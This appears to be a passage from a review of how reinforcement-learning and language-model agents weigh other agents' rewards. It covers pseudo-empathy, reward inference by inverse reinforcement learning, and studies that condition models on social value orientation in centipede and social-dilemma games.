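An agent that puts itself in another's place but keeps its own utilities can go wrong when their utilities differ. In the concert game, Bach together is worth 6 to A, so A assumes it is worth 6 to B, sees no conflict and goes to Bach. B counts Mozart together as worth 4 to both, also sees no conflict and goes to Mozart. Each ends up alone with a utility of 1. Coplan calls this way of taking another's perspective pseudo-empathy. The same method works well at the bottleneck, because a unit of waiting is equally bad for both vehicles.

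### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain an agent's choices. This can reveal preferences that differ from the observer's, but it requires an assumption about how the other agent decides, usually that it is more likely to choose better options. If B keeps missing the apples it reaches for, an observer that assumes B is competent may conclude that B doesn't want any. Self-reference avoids this error because it uses only what happens to B. But an observer that likes apples would then wrongly credit B with pleasure whenever B ate an apple it disliked.

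*Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) builds on the simultaneous version of *Be Considerate* but drops the assumptions that the agent knows the possible reward functions and that the designer fixes the weights. The agent infers the other's reward by inverse reinforcement learning. It then sets the weight on that reward separately for each action, raising it when the action would leave the other worse off than the agent and lowering it when the action would leave the other better off.

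In a version of the game Pac-Man, the learner controls Pac-Man and gets a reward of 50 for harming the ghost after eating a power pellet. After training, its weight on the ghost's reward was 0.73 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.14 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. It won often and harmed the ghost less than a selfish player did. Some fixed weights did about as well, but a designer would have to find them first.

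The inferred rewards were less convincing. In one maze, the other agent could reach a pellet only if the learner opened a door. The method correctly inferred that the other agent liked eating its own pellets (inferred reward 3.2). But it also inferred that the agent disliked the open door (−2.3), probably because the benefit came much later, and disliked the learner eating the learner's pellets (−3.3), possibly because the game ended when the learner had eaten its last one. The learner finished its own task less often when it reacted more strongly to differences between the two agents' prospects.

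An agent's behaviour doesn't determine the scale of its reward function, just as it doesn't determine the scale of its utility function. Senadeera and colleagues rescale the inferred rewards so that their absolute values add up to the same total as the learner's own. This is a convenient rule for comparing the two agents, but it is as much a designer's judgement as the shared value system of Kampik and colleagues. Self-reference provides a common scale without rescaling because it assumes that the two agents don't differ.

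The two methods could correct each other. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* suggests that an agent could start from its own reward model and adjust it to fit others' choices. In *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral research plan, Senadeera (2022) had already proposed separating rewards that both agents share, such as the penalty for getting hurt, from those tied to each agent's task. The agent would use its own experience for the shared rewards.

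### Language models told to weigh others' payoffs

Language-model agents seem to use self-reference without being trained to. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that did not know an opponent's private payoffs applied their own payoff formula to the opponent, according to their written reasoning. The study's model of their behaviour predicts that they will miss the best joint outcome when the players differ a lot.

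A designer can also tell a language model how much to care about other agents' rewards. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass a pot that starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever takes gets three quarters of the pot and ends the game. If the player on the sixth and last turn passes, both get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

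The game gives a prediction to check the models against. Suppose a player expects its partner to take on the next turn. The weight on others, λ, at which passing becomes better is then (with the mover's payoff first):

| Turn | If the mover takes | If it passes and the partner takes | Passing is better if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30, 10 | 20, 60 | 0.17 |
| **2** | 60, 20 | 30, 90 | 0.30 |
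| **3** | 90, 30 | 40, 120 | 0.36 |
| **4** | 120, 40 | 50, 150 | 0.39 |
| **5** | 150, 50 | 60, 180 | 0.41 |

The three most common orientations in the study's data were 8, 35 and 37 degrees, which correspond to λ values of about 0.12, 0.41 and 0.43. An agent at 8 degrees would take immediately, while agents at 35 and 37 degrees would pass on all five turns, though the λ at 35 degrees is barely high enough for this.

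Saponara and colleagues took 56 profiles from those people. Each prompt listed one profile's six earlier choices about dividing points with a stranger, gave the resulting score and its label, and told the model to act accordingly. They recorded the model's probability of taking on each turn. Across the eight models together, a higher score made taking less likely on every turn except the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where passing hurts both players. Taking also generally became more likely as the game went on, as expected from the rising thresholds, with exceptions on the fourth and sixth turns.

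The aim was to imitate people, and the profiles helped only partly. In the equal-shares version, the average gap between the models' probabilities of taking and people's fell from 0.46 to 0.28, and in the other version it fell from 0.32 to 0.24. In the version that ends with nothing, a player tossing a coin on each turn still came closer to the human data than six of the eight models. Without profiles, GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-shares version, and its successor, GPT-5.4, always took from the third turn on. The models answered without reasoning first, and three mostly failed a test of whether they understood the rules. Because the prompt included the label, a model could also have played the part of a generous person without weighing any payoffs.

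*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mixed strategies from models given a "Collective" prompt with strategies from models given a "Selfish" one. In its collective-risk dilemma, a group does best when half its members cooperate. Groups did well once the share of Collective strategies reached about 40% for Claude, 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini. In groups with mostly Selfish strategies, results got worse faster as the group grew.

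Agents can cooperate without weighing anyone's rewards. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language-model agents played a game in which players pay into a fund to avert a shared loss. Many paid even when there was no risk and paying could not raise their own payoff. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered removed most of these contributions, but only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then paid little at low risk and its fair share at high risk.

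In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to measure the weights that language models use. They gave models 24 profiles that ranked the model's own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment differently, and had them play three social dilemmas. They then inferred the weights that best explained each model's moves, allowing for short-sighted planning and random slips. The broad priorities matched the instructions, but the exact weights varied with the model and the game. Weights inferred from one game helped to predict play in the others, but standard preference questionnaires did not do so consistently. A designer who tells a language model to give its partner a weight of 0.4 should therefore check the weight implied by the model's moves, preferably in more than one game.
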